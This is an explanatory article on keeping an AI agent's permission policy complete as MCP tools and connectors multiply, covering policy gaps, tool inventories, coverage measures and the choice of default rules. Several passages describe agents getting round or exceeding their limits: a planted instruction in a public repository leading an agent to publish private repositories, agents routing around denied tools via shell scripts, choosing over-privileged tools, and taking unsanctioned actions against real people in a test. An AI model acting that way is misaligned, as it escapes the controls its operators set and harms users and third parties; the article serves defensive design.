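# Keeping an AI agent's permission policy complete as tools and integrations are added

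## Agents, tools and what makes a permission policy complete

A permission policy for an AI agent is a set of rules that decides whether each action the agent attempts runs, stops, or waits for a person's approval. Companies need one because agents act on live systems, such as by sending email, paying out refunds and changing customer records. Policy writers base the rules on the actions the agent can take at the time. As suppliers add and rewrite functions in their services and the company connects more services, the rules gradually stop matching what the agent can do. Administrators of firewalls and cloud accounts have a similar problem when old rules stay in force long after the network or the staff has changed.

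An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It requests an operation, reads the result and requests the next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages and writes a file. Each of these operations is a tool, with a name, a description and typed arguments. A connector is an integration that gives an agent the tools of one outside service.

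Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project that maintains the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application that runs the model and connects to the servers.

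A customer-support agent at an online shop might have 60 tools across five connectors: a ticketing system with 16, a customer database with 14, a payment service with 12, a shipping carrier with 10 and an email account with 8. The tools range from harmless lookups to operations that move money.

### One call, from request to execution

A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The host has already sent each server a `tools/list` request, and each server has returned a list of its tools, with each tool's name, argument schema and usually a plain-language description. The model is given these lists along with the ticket. It looks up the order, then requests `refund_payment` with an order number and an amount of 85 dollars. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text in a fixed format. The host, which is ordinary software, still has to act on it.

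The policy check happens here. Anthropic documents six steps for agents that run on its Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers. The first step runs hooks, the operator's own small programs, which can refuse the call. Deny rules come second and ask rules third. If none of these settles the matter, the fourth step applies the session's permission mode, a general setting that can, for instance, approve all file edits in a project. Allow rules come fifth. If the call is still unresolved, it goes to a callback, a function through which the operator's code or a person decides. The shop has an ask rule for refunds, so the call leaves the sequence at the third step, and a supervisor checks the amount and approves it. The program around the model carries out these steps. Anthropic stresses that instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but don't affect what the program permits.

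The order of the steps is part of the policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules, then ask, then allow. Docker's agent software uses the same three lists but checks deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose the shop allows every payment tool and adds an ask rule for `refund_payment`. Claude Code reaches the ask rule first and prompts the supervisor, while Docker's software reaches the allow rule first and lets the refund go through without a prompt. Copying the lists unchanged from one product to the other therefore changes the policy.

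After approval, the host sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The July 2026 version of MCP also puts the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway between host and server can authorize the call without reading the message body. A gateway that checks only the name treats an $85 refund and an $8,500 refund the same way. The server's developer can also have an argument copied into a header, but the MCP specification limits this to text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The payment server then runs the refund and returns a result, and the model goes on to its next step, perhaps emailing the customer.

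MCP itself supplies little of this judgement. Its designers deliberately left the authorization of tool calls to the host, according to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026). The standard does specify access to servers. In the current revision, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) analyses, each access token works for one server only. A valid token establishes that the shop's agent may connect to the payment service, but only the shop's own policy can determine whether the shop wants a particular refund.

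### Why every policy with a default is formally complete

Researchers on access control usually treat a policy as a mathematical function from requests to decisions. In many policy languages, as Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, describe them, a request has four parts: the subject who asks, the resource, the action, and the environment, which takes in the time of day and the subject's earlier actions. For an agent that calls tools the function becomes

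π(agent, tool, arguments, context) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}

where the context holds the customer's record, the conversation so far and the calls the agent has already made. The refund above is one input to this function, and its value is "ask".

Nobody can write out a decision for every input, because the arguments alone have endless combinations. So people write rules that match groups of inputs, plus a default rule that decides any call no specific rule matches. A wildcard is a rule that matches every operation in a family, including ones added later. In Claude Code, for example, `mcp__puppeteer__*` matches every tool of the server named "puppeteer".

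Tschantz and Krishnamurthi define a policy language as total if every policy in it assigns some decision to every request. A default rule is enough to guarantee this. If at least one specific rule matches a call, the order of evaluation picks the decision, and if none matches, the default applies. This holds whatever the specific rules contain, and even if there are none. A policy that consists of the single line "deny everything" is total, and so is one that consists of "allow everything". When the ticketing supplier releases a 61st tool, the shop's policy immediately assigns a decision to any call to it, although nobody at the shop has heard of the tool.

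A policy should be total so that the software has a decision for every call, but totality does not show whether anyone thought about those decisions. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi discuss a related problem, in which two departments merge their policies. Each department has requests it wants to prohibit and others it does not care about, and if both come out as "deny", the merged policy does not distinguish them. They favour a separate decision, "not applicable", for the second group, and they see a use for explicit denials in showing when a policy withholds access "by desire rather than by default". In the shop's logs, a block on `delete_customer` likewise looks the same whether someone judged the tool too dangerous or nobody ever looked at it.

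So "complete" must mean that every decision is intended. A default can meet that standard. If someone has examined `delete_customer` and chosen to leave it to a default of deny, the refusal is intended, and an explicit rule would only record that choice.

### Policy gaps, too strict and too permissive

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, turn this idea into a definition. They compare two policies. The specified policy, S below, is what the documents, prompts and business rules given to the agent amount to. The required policy, R, is what the organisation actually needs. A state σ is a snapshot of the surroundings, such as database records and the conversation, and an action a is a tool call with its concrete arguments. The policy gap is the set of cases on which the two disagree:

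Gap(S, R) = {(σ, a) : S(σ, a) ≠ R(σ, a)}

The specification is complete when this set is empty.

A disagreement can run in either direction, and the airline rules in their test material supply both. One rule lets the agent offer a certificate to an eligible passenger who complains about a delayed flight "and wants to change or cancel". The airline meant to compensate for the delay, whatever the passenger did next. An agent that follows the text refuses the passenger who complains and keeps the booking, so the specified policy is too strict. Another rule grants insured passengers a refund when they cancel for health or weather reasons, where the airline meant any legitimate unforeseen circumstance. Here the first correction overshot: the broadened rule let through a voluntary cancellation that did not qualify, and the policy had become too permissive. A second correction, separating unforeseen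 reasons from voluntary ones, closed the gap. (PolicyBank is a method for making such repairs from a developer's feedback.)

Choi and colleagues use two decisions, permit and deny. The directions still make sense with "ask" added if the decisions are ordered deny, ask, allow. The policy is then too permissive wherever S is closer to allow than R is. An 8,500-dollar refund that goes out unreviewed is a gap even if the supervisor would have approved it, because the shop wanted someone to review it first.

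An agent may disobey a written rule because it reasons badly, which a better model helps with, but in a policy gap the agent follows the rule and the rule is wrong. On the airline tasks of a customer-service benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 66 per cent of the time on the original set and 1 per cent of the time on 21 variants that Choi and colleagues built around policy gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 62 and 30 per cent of the time. These differences somewhat overstate the effect of gaps, because the team found the gaps by looking at tasks that four leading models, including these two, consistently failed. All three classes of gap they report make the written policy too strict. This may reflect how gaps are discovered more than how often policies are too strict or too lenient, since customers complain when they are wrongly refused but have no reason to report an undeserved refund.

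Nobody can compute the whole gap for a real agent, because the required policy is only partly written down, and the rest is known only to the people who run the shop. Coverage is a rougher measure that a team can calculate. It is the share of reachable tools for which someone has made a permission decision that still fits the tool. If the shop's staff reviewed all 60 tools before launch and got every decision right, coverage at launch would be 100 per cent and the gap would be empty.

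### Four ways a complete policy becomes incomplete

**A tool is added.** The ticketing supplier releases `export_tickets`, which copies the whole ticket history to a file. Under MCP, a server's list of tools may change over time, and a server that has declared support for change notices should notify the clients that subscribed to them. The shop's agent now has 61 tools, although the staff didn't install or approve the new one. Either a wildcard or the default rule, which differs between products, now governs it. If the staff allowed the ticketing connector with a wildcard, the agent can run the export without a prompt from the first day. Coverage has fallen only to 60 of 61 tools, or 98 per cent, but in that figure a bulk export of customer complaints counts the same as a lookup of opening hours.

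**A tool changes under the same name.** Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an external service while its name and arguments stay the same. At the shop this could be `get_tracking`, if the carrier started passing customers' addresses to an analytics firm. The specified policy would still return "allow" although the required policy is now "deny", and nothing in the rule file would record the change. The policy misses it because approvals commonly attach to a tool's identifier, as *Options, Not Clicks* observes, whereas the shop cares about the tool's effect. No central authority verifies that names and descriptions fully describe what MCP tools do, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). If the carrier changes its server's code but not the published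 definition, the host can't detect the change by comparing definitions. After this change and the previous one, the specified decisions match the required ones for 59 of the 61 tools.

**Tools combine in new ways.** A support agent may routinely read customer records and send email, but by doing one after the other it can send a record to any address. Zhou and Zhang state the principle that permission to read a document need not include authority to transmit it. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which each call may be permissible on its own while the sequence goes beyond the task the user set. MCP's authorization specification has no standard way to forbid a combination of capabilities, as *AgentCap* (2026) points out, so an organization that wants such a rule has to enforce it by other means.

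There are too many combinations of tools to review by hand. Sixty tools form 3,540 ordered pairs of different tools, and a 61st tool adds another 120, before counting sequences of three. Most pairs are harmless. The function π can handle the dangerous ones because its context includes earlier calls. For example, a rule could block mail to outside addresses once the agent has opened a customer record. A rule that checks only the tool and its arguments cannot do this. Coverage counts only single tools, so it can be 100 per cent even when the policy lets an agent send customer records out by email.

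**The agent itself changes.** The model, the instructions, the subagents or the job can change while the tools stay the same. Claude Code has an "auto" mode in which a second model reviews actions before they run. If the operator switches the session to a model that this mode does not support, the session drops to the default mode, and calls that need approval and match no allow rule go to the operator's callback instead. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of its task, raise a harder problem. Anthropic warns that they may have different instructions and less constrained behaviour than the main agent, yet they inherit its permission mode when that mode bypasses approval. *Delegation Without Trust* treats it as common practice in agent frameworks for a single broad credential to pass unchanged from the main agent to its subagents and tools. Even narrow limits can fail when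 an agent delegates to several others. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent authorised to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each limited to one item, and the user ends up with two items even though both agents stayed within their limits.

A change of job is the easiest of these to overlook because no software changes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing code, and then to summarise the same issue. The first task needs write access to the comment box, but the second needs only read access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions that the work needs. Under that principle, the write access should end with the first task. The shop faces the same choice on a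 larger scale if it moves its support agent from handling refunds to writing weekly summaries of complaints, because all 12 payment tools will still have rules that somebody carefully chose for the refund work.

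## Listing the tools an agent can reach and measuring how many the policy covers

To calculate coverage, a team needs to know which tools its agent can reach and which of them someone has made a decision about. The decisions are mostly in the rule file and review notes. Nobody keeps a complete list of the tools, because they come from outside services, the host program, files in a project folder, and scripts the agent wrote itself. If the shop from the previous section counted only the tools in its five connectors, it would find 60, but it could miss a shell that lets the agent run any program on the computer.

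### Building the inventory

The first step is to find the connectors. Each host lists its MCP servers in a configuration file, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) identifies the main ones. Claude Desktop uses `claude_desktop_config.json`, Claude Code uses `.claude.json`, OpenAI's Codex uses `config.toml`, and the code editors VS Code and Cursor each use an `mcp.json`. These files are in the user's profile, but many hosts also read a second file in the project folder, which lets a developer add a server for one project only. The paper's open-source detector for agents on Windows computers misses those servers because it reads only the profile. An inventory therefore has to search the code repositories too.

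The team then sends each server a `tools/list` request. The request should use the agent's own credentials, because the Model Context Protocol allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. An administrator's token could return tools that the agent can't call, and a restricted test account could omit tools that the agent can call. Long lists come in pages, and the script has to fetch them all. Since the protocol's July 2026 revision, each response includes how long a client may treat a stored copy as fresh, so the team should query the server directly rather than read the host's cache. For every tool, the team saves the name, description, argument schema and date.

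Some of an agent's tools don't appear on any MCP server's list. The host has its own tools, typically for editing files, fetching web pages and running shell commands. A setup can also include hooks, subagents and skills, which are packaged instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public code repositories that contained an assembled agent setup. They found skills in 1,988 of them, MCP configuration in 1,063 and subagents in 773. An inventory of MCP servers alone would have been empty for 60 per cent of these setups. The sample favours projects that advertise their agent tooling, so the share inside companies may differ.

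A skill can also change the permission decisions for tools the team has already listed. In Claude Code, the tools named in a skill's `allowed-tools` field run without a prompt until the user's next message, unless an ask or deny rule applies. All other tools stay available, although the field's name suggests a restriction. Kapner and colleagues found broad `allowed-tools` entries in 101 setups.

Tools that agents write are the hardest to list, because they have no supplier and no installer. Canale and Soulis describe agents that leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and new MCP servers, all running with the user's own rights. Looking for suspicious behaviour doesn't work well, since an ordinary installer also holds a connection open and runs commands. They tested detection methods on a single workstation, using 12 synthetic agents and 9 ordinary workloads. Two rules based on behaviour flagged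 every harmless program built to act like an agent. Their own detector, which also checks whether a program communicates with a known AI service, flagged none of these and found every agent in most runs. But it detected an agent that worked only intermittently in about one scan out of three, so a single scan isn't enough.

The last step is to join the list of tools to the rules. For each tool, the team works out which rule would decide a call, following the product's own order of evaluation, and notes when someone last reviewed the tool. Suppose the shop has switched on the host's shell and the agent has saved a script for a weekly refund report. Part of the joined list might look like this:

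| Tool | Where the team found it | What decides a call | Last review | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_payment` | payment server | ask rule | at launch | yes |
| `get_tracking` | carrier's server | allow rule | before the carrier changed the tool | no |
| `export_tickets` | ticketing server | wildcard that allows the whole connector | never | no |
| `bash` | host program | default rule | never | no |
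| `refund_report.py` | script the agent wrote | whatever governs `bash` | never | no |

All five tools have a decision, but only one has a decision that somebody made for its current version. The staff can enter "no" for `get_tracking` only if they know about the change.

It is easy to misidentify which rule applies, even with software. Kapner and colleagues' scanner classed a wildcard approval for `find`, a file-search utility, as permission to run any program, because `find` has an option that executes other commands. The program they had written to check the scanner made the same mistake. Claude Code excludes that option from wildcard approvals, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. Running a few sample calls through the real product would catch such errors.

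### How much organisations fail to list

A January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, suggests that most organisations would find something they didn't expect. In the previous year, 82 per cent of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. Yet 68 per cent reported high confidence in what they could see. The unknown agents were most often found in internal automation and scripting (51 per cent) and on language-model platforms (47 per cent). Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

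Scans of computers give a firmer count of what people install. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8 per cent of developers had at least one MCP server and 43 per cent had two or more AI coding environments. It doesn't give the share of those servers that employers had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* reports a finding by the security company Reco that 80 per cent of AI tools in large enterprises ran without oversight. "Tools" there seems to mean whole applications rather than single operations. Snyk and Reco also sell security products, and none of the three sources counts the tools that an agent can reach but its policy doesn't list.

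### Why a count of names misleads

A complete list of tool names can still leave out most of what an agent can do. A shell is one tool whose only argument is a line of text, but the agent can use it to read files, delete them or send them elsewhere. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) describes shell access as all-or-nothing, whereas an MCP connector exposes only the operations it declares. Rules on the text of the command restrict less than they appear to. Kapner and colleagues found 67 setups that pre-approved unrestricted shell access or a similarly powerful command. One such rule, `Bash(python:*)`, appears to permit a single program but lets the agent run any Python script, including one it has just written.

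Connectors can be just as general. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers an MCP server for its entire programming interface, which has more than 2,500 endpoints (addresses that each perform one kind of operation). The server has only two tools. Carey explains in *Code Mode* that the agent uses `search` to find the endpoints it needs, then passes `execute` a short program that calls them. Cloudflare uses this design because describing each operation as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens of the model's input, while the two tools take about 1,000.

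If the shop added this server and reviewed both tools, it would have reviewed all 62 tool names but individually reviewed only 60 of roughly 2,560 operations, or 2 per cent. When Cloudflare launches a product, the same two tools can call it without any new definition, so the number of names stays the same even though the agent can reach more operations.

For a general tool, the inventory should record what its credential permits. Users select permissions when connecting to Cloudflare's server, which limits the token to those permissions. A token that can only read DNS records restricts `execute` to reading them, whatever program the model writes. Cloudflare's developer documentation states more generally that code execution does not replace authorization.

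General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run code, account for a large part of actual use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and found that general-purpose tools made up 14 per cent of the tools and 45 per cent of the downloads. Downloads count installations, not calls, and developers are over-represented among the people who install these packages.

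A narrow tool can also run on a server with much wider powers. For *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from an online marketplace. They parsed the code automatically, skipping third-party libraries, and matched its calls against a list of sensitive functions in four categories. System functions start other programs or change their environment, file functions read and write files, network functions open connections, and memory functions work on memory directly.

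| Category | Applications with such calls | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | 1,237 | 48% |
| File | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Nearly half of these servers contain code that can start programs or alter their environment, whatever their tools are called. The team notes that servers often run directly on the user's machine with little isolation. The method detects calls in the code but can't establish that any tool ever reaches them. It may also miss other calls because it leaves out the libraries.

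Li and colleagues also concluded that less popular applications use dangerous functions more aggressively, but their own data suggest the opposite. They report 1,837 "API calls" for applications with at most ten stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site, far more than for any other group. The totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, so they must be counts of applications, and this group's total is highest because it contains the most applications. The share with system calls rises with popularity, from 45 per cent of applications with at most ten stars to 68 per cent of those with 101 to 1,000 and 91 per cent of those with 1,001 to 10,000. Popular projects may just contain more code, but a high star count is still no reason to leave a server out of the inventory.

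An agent's network connection also extends its reach. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 exercise in which the institute ran a cyber-security test 122 times with internet access deliberately open. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations without breaking out of their sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, interprets this as a case of agents being able to do more than they were meant to have the authority to do.

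### Coverage by tool, by risk and by argument

The simplest measure counts tools. If T is the set of tools the agent can reach and K is the set of those with a decision that someone made and that still fits, then

C = |K| / |T|

A weighted version gives each tool i a weight wᵢ for the harm it could do, so that a lookup no longer counts as much as a bulk export:

C_w = (sum of wᵢ over K) / (sum of wᵢ over T)

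*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes weights for scoring authority that would also work for measuring policy coverage. Reading counts 1, writing counts 3, and administering, which means changing settings or other people's permissions, counts 9.

The weights matter most when a team has a backlog. Say the shop now has 216 tools, of which 144 read, 61 write and 11 administer, for a total weight of 426. The staff have reviewed 164 tools, so unweighted coverage is 76 per cent regardless of which ones they chose. If they reviewed the risky tools first and the remaining 52 are all read-only, weighted coverage is 88 per cent. If they started with the easy ones and still have 44 writing tools and 8 administering tools to review, it is 52 per cent.

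These weights do not account for confidentiality, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge. The bulk export tool `export_tickets` would get a weight of 1 because it only reads data. A team that handles personal data needs to raise the weight of such tools or mark them separately.

Someone also has to sort the tools into classes, and software does this imperfectly. Stein had a language model label each tool as one that perceives, reasons or acts, and human validators agreed with it 81 per cent of the time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* explains that labelling a harmless tool "dangerous" usually causes an unneeded prompt or block, while labelling a dangerous tool "harmless" may keep the rule meant for it from applying. People should therefore check the tools the software puts in the lowest class, at least where a mistake would do serious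 harm.

The third measure covers the arguments in a call. The team divides the possible arguments into classes it would want to treat differently, then calculates the percentage of classes it has decided how to handle. For `refund_payment`, it might use three bands of amount and separate the customer's own orders from another customer's, which makes six classes. Suppose the shop replaces its ask rule with one that allows refunds under 100 dollars and asks above that. If the staff thought only about customers' own orders, they have decided on three of the six classes, and the new rule lets the agent refund another customer's 85-dollar order without a prompt. Coverage by tool would still count `refund_payment` as fully covered. The percentage depends on how finely the team draws the classes, so it is useful for tracking one policy over time but not for comparing two companies.

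The resource is often the most important argument in a tool call. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older, broad type of access token. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools and access to that repository. If the user can open 50 repositories, the agent has about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository but needs only two. Agents do use such excess access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 per cent of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

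### What happens when tools arrive faster than reviews

A single measurement goes out of date, and simple arithmetic gives a sense of how fast. Start with N tools, all reviewed. Each week a new tools arrive and the staff review r of them. After t weeks there are N + at tools and N + rt reviewed ones. If r is smaller than a, coverage is

C(t) = (N + rt) / (N + at) = r/a + (1 − r/a) × N / (N + at)

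The second form separates r/a, which stays constant, from the extra coverage the original tools add, which shrinks as they become a smaller share of the total. Coverage therefore falls towards r/a, unless r is at least as large as a, in which case it stays at 100 per cent.

With the shop's 60 tools, six arrivals a week and four reviews, the numbers run as follows:

| Weeks | Tools | Reviewed | Waiting | Coverage |
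|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 26 | 216 | 164 | 52 | 76% |
| 52 | 372 | 268 | 104 | 72% |
| limit | – | – | – | 67% |

Half of the eventual loss in coverage happens in the first ten weeks, as the number of tools doubles. After that, the percentage looks almost stable while the backlog keeps growing by two tools a week, so a team that watches only the percentage could think the problem had stopped getting worse. Raising r to five would bring coverage at week 26 to 88 per cent. Turning away two of the six new tools each week would hold coverage at 100 per cent with no extra reviewing.

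The starting numbers are plausible, though nobody seems to have published a direct count of tools per agent. Stein's 177,436 tools are spread across 19,388 servers, about nine each, so six new tools a week correspond to two new servers every three weeks. Among the developers with MCP servers in Snyk's scan, the top 1 per cent ran 13 or more at once. At nine tools each, 13 servers would have almost 120 tools. The number of tools per server varies widely, and the GitHub server has about 40.

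The model assumes that the rates are constant, the team starts with no backlog and never removes a tool, every review is correct, every tool counts the same, and the inventory is complete. It also assumes that a decision stays valid once made, which is probably the most generous assumption. If 1 per cent of the reviewed tools changed enough each week to void their approval, about 138 decisions would still be valid by week 26, and coverage would be 64 per cent instead of 76. At that rate of change, four reviews a week can keep at most 400 approvals current, because 1 per cent of 400 is four. Coverage therefore tends to zero as the number of tools grows without limit.

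Tools missing from the inventory lower the policy's true coverage, but the team can't see the drop. If the shop's agent could reach 54 unlisted tools, the 164 reviewed tools would be 61 per cent of the real total, but the staff would still report 76 per cent.

New tools may also arrive at an increasing rate. Canale and Soulis argue from stated assumptions, not measurements, that once agents build tools, and some of those tools are agents that build more, the number of tools grows exponentially whenever new ones appear faster than the organisation retires them. Stein gives figures for how often agents help to build tools. AI coding agents had helped to create 6 per cent of new public MCP servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. If growth is exponential, a fixed number of reviews a week can't keep pace, so coverage would again fall towards zero.

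### Pairs of tools

The number of possible tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. If order doesn't matter, n tools form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the shop's 60 tools form 1,770 pairs. After 26 weeks it has 216 tools, which form 23,220 pairs. That is 3.6 times as many tools and 13 times as many pairs. The staff would have to examine an average of 825 new pairs a week to cover them all, and they are already behind with four tools.

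Rules about single tools leave all of these pairs undecided, including the 13,366 pairs among the 164 reviewed tools. The GitHub assistant illustrates the danger. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which someone planted an instruction in a public repository, and an agent that read it then opened its user's private repositories and published their contents. Tools that only read can also be a problem. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes the case where an agent infers a private fact by combining sources that are each harmless alone.

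One remedy is to write rules for pairs of tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a composition policy that assigns allow, deny or audit to every ordered pair, to control whether the second tool may run after the first in the same task. But a full table for 216 tools has 46,656 entries, including each tool paired with itself, and a team would have to leave nearly all of them to a default.

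Labelling each tool takes far less work. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent may have no more than two of three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. Each tool then needs three yes-or-no judgements, 648 for the shop's 216 tools, and software can use those answers to check every combination of tools, including sequences of three or more. In their design, a label stays with the session after the agent gives up the tool, because what the agent has read is still in its context. They present the design as a proposal and leave open how well it works in practice.

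A strict rule would stop the shop's support agent from doing its job, because an agent that reads a complaint, looks up the order and replies has all three properties. Customers write the tickets, so reading one exposes the agent to untrusted input. The customer database is sensitive, and email goes outside the shop. The shop could instead use the labels to place an ask rule that requires a person to approve each outgoing email once a session has involved both a ticket and a customer record.

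## Deciding what happens to a tool that no rule mentions

By week 26, the shop in the running example has 52 tools that nobody has reviewed. The agent can still request any of them, and if no wildcard matches, the default rule determines whether the call is denied, allowed or referred to a person. Each default will be wrong for some of the 52 tools, and the errors differ in their consequences and in how soon anyone notices them.

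### How each default fails

Wrongly denying a call usually stops work that someone wanted done, so someone notices. Microsoft's *Data policies* describes this for Power Platform, the company's system for building business apps, automated workflows and agents. If an administrator blocks a connector that people already use, anyone editing a workflow that depends on it can't save the workflow and sees an error message showing that a policy blocks the connector. A workflow that runs on a schedule reports a broken connection. The people affected complain, and the administrator learns that the rule was too strict.

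Agents weaken this signal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to try other paths after a refusal. If the shop blocks a new tool that looks up the status of a refund, its agent may guess the status from the order record and send the customer a wrong answer, and the staff won't see an error. An agent with a shell might write a script that contacts the payment service directly. A team that denies tools by default therefore needs to log refused calls and read the log. Logging won't help if the host hides blocked tools from the model, because the model then won't make any calls to them that could be refused and logged.

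A wrongly allowed call looks like any other successful call. One could easily have occurred in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant whose connectors to outside apps could only read data until autumn 2026. Microsoft began rolling out write actions in early October and announced their general availability on 9 November, according to Heil's *Copilot Cowork Governance* (2026). Copilot can now create, update and delete data in another app if the connector's publisher offers the tools. Under a default of allow, an office that had approved such a connector because it was read-only would have let Copilot delete records without anyone deciding to. Microsoft set the default to ask, so Copilot requests confirmation before each change unless the user has picked "Always allow" for that tool, according to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026).

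Defaulting to "ask" avoids both errors if someone is there to answer and pays attention. In Anthropic's hosted agent service for developers, a session that needs approval waits indefinitely, according to Anthropic's *Permission policies*. A job that starts in the evening could stop at its first unlisted tool and still be waiting in the morning.

### How carefully people answer approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97 per cent by August 2026. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them requests they should refuse.

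Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. Claude Code users do refuse other requests, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they can at least see from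 a plan what the agent is about to do.

Asking the user to approve a tool that no rule mentions doesn't always prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but lets the agent run any code in the script. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The paper covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often review fails.

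Those 80 reports also show how a default of ask can turn into a default of allow. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a team shouldn't automatically turn repeated approvals into an allow rule. Close supervision may not help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers using coding agents, suggests that those who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary read approval requests less closely.

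### An illustrative cost comparison

A team can choose between the defaults by estimating how much each would cost while a tool waits for review. The dollar amounts and probabilities below are invented to show the method, except for the rates at which reviewers catch dangerous calls.

Let p be the chance that a tool causes harm before staff review it, and h the size of the resulting loss. The expected loss from allowing the tool is then p × h. Let q be the chance that the agent needs the tool in the same period, and d the loss from the delay if it can't use it. The expected loss from denying the tool is q × d.

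With q = 0.3 and d = $200, denying a tool costs $60. If the tool can write, with p = 0.002 and h = $50,000, allowing it costs $100, so the shop should deny it. If the tool can only read, with the same p but h = $5,000, allowing it costs $10, so the shop should allow it.

Asking adds the reviewer's skill and time. If the reviewer catches a share c of the harmful calls, and answers n prompts at a cost of m each, the cost is

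(1 − c) × p × h + n × m

If 40 prompts arrive before the review and each takes 15 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, the prompts cost $10. Asking about the writing tool then costs $96 at the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, which is slightly less than allowing it. At the 5 per cent they caught late in a session, asking costs $105, which is more than allowing it. Asking becomes cheaper than denying only if the reviewer catches more than half of the harmful calls. For the reading tool, even a reviewer who caught every harmful call would save only $10, the same amount that the prompts cost.

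Now take one week's arrivals at the shop, six tools, of which four read and two write:

| Default | Four reading tools | Two writing tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $40 | $200 | $240 |
| Deny everything | $240 | $120 | $360 |
| Ask about everything, catching 13.6% | $75 | $193 | $267 |
| Allow reading, deny writing | $40 | $120 | $160 |
| Allow reading, ask about writing, catching 89% | $40 | $42 | $82 |

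Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the testers' dangerous commands (last row). A careful person with few prompts to answer might block as large a share, but no published figure shows this.

Setting defaults by risk costs the least here, and denying everything costs the most, though that last result depends heavily on the invented numbers. At p = 0.001, allowing a writing tool costs $50, which is less than denying it costs. At p = 0.01, allowing it costs $500. Nobody knows p to within a factor of ten for an unexamined tool, and the shop can recover from a hundred delays more easily than from one emptied database. These are reasons to deny writing tools even where allowing them costs slightly less on average. Faster reviews would lower the costs of both allowing and denying, because harm and need would have less time to arise, but would barely change which is cheaper.

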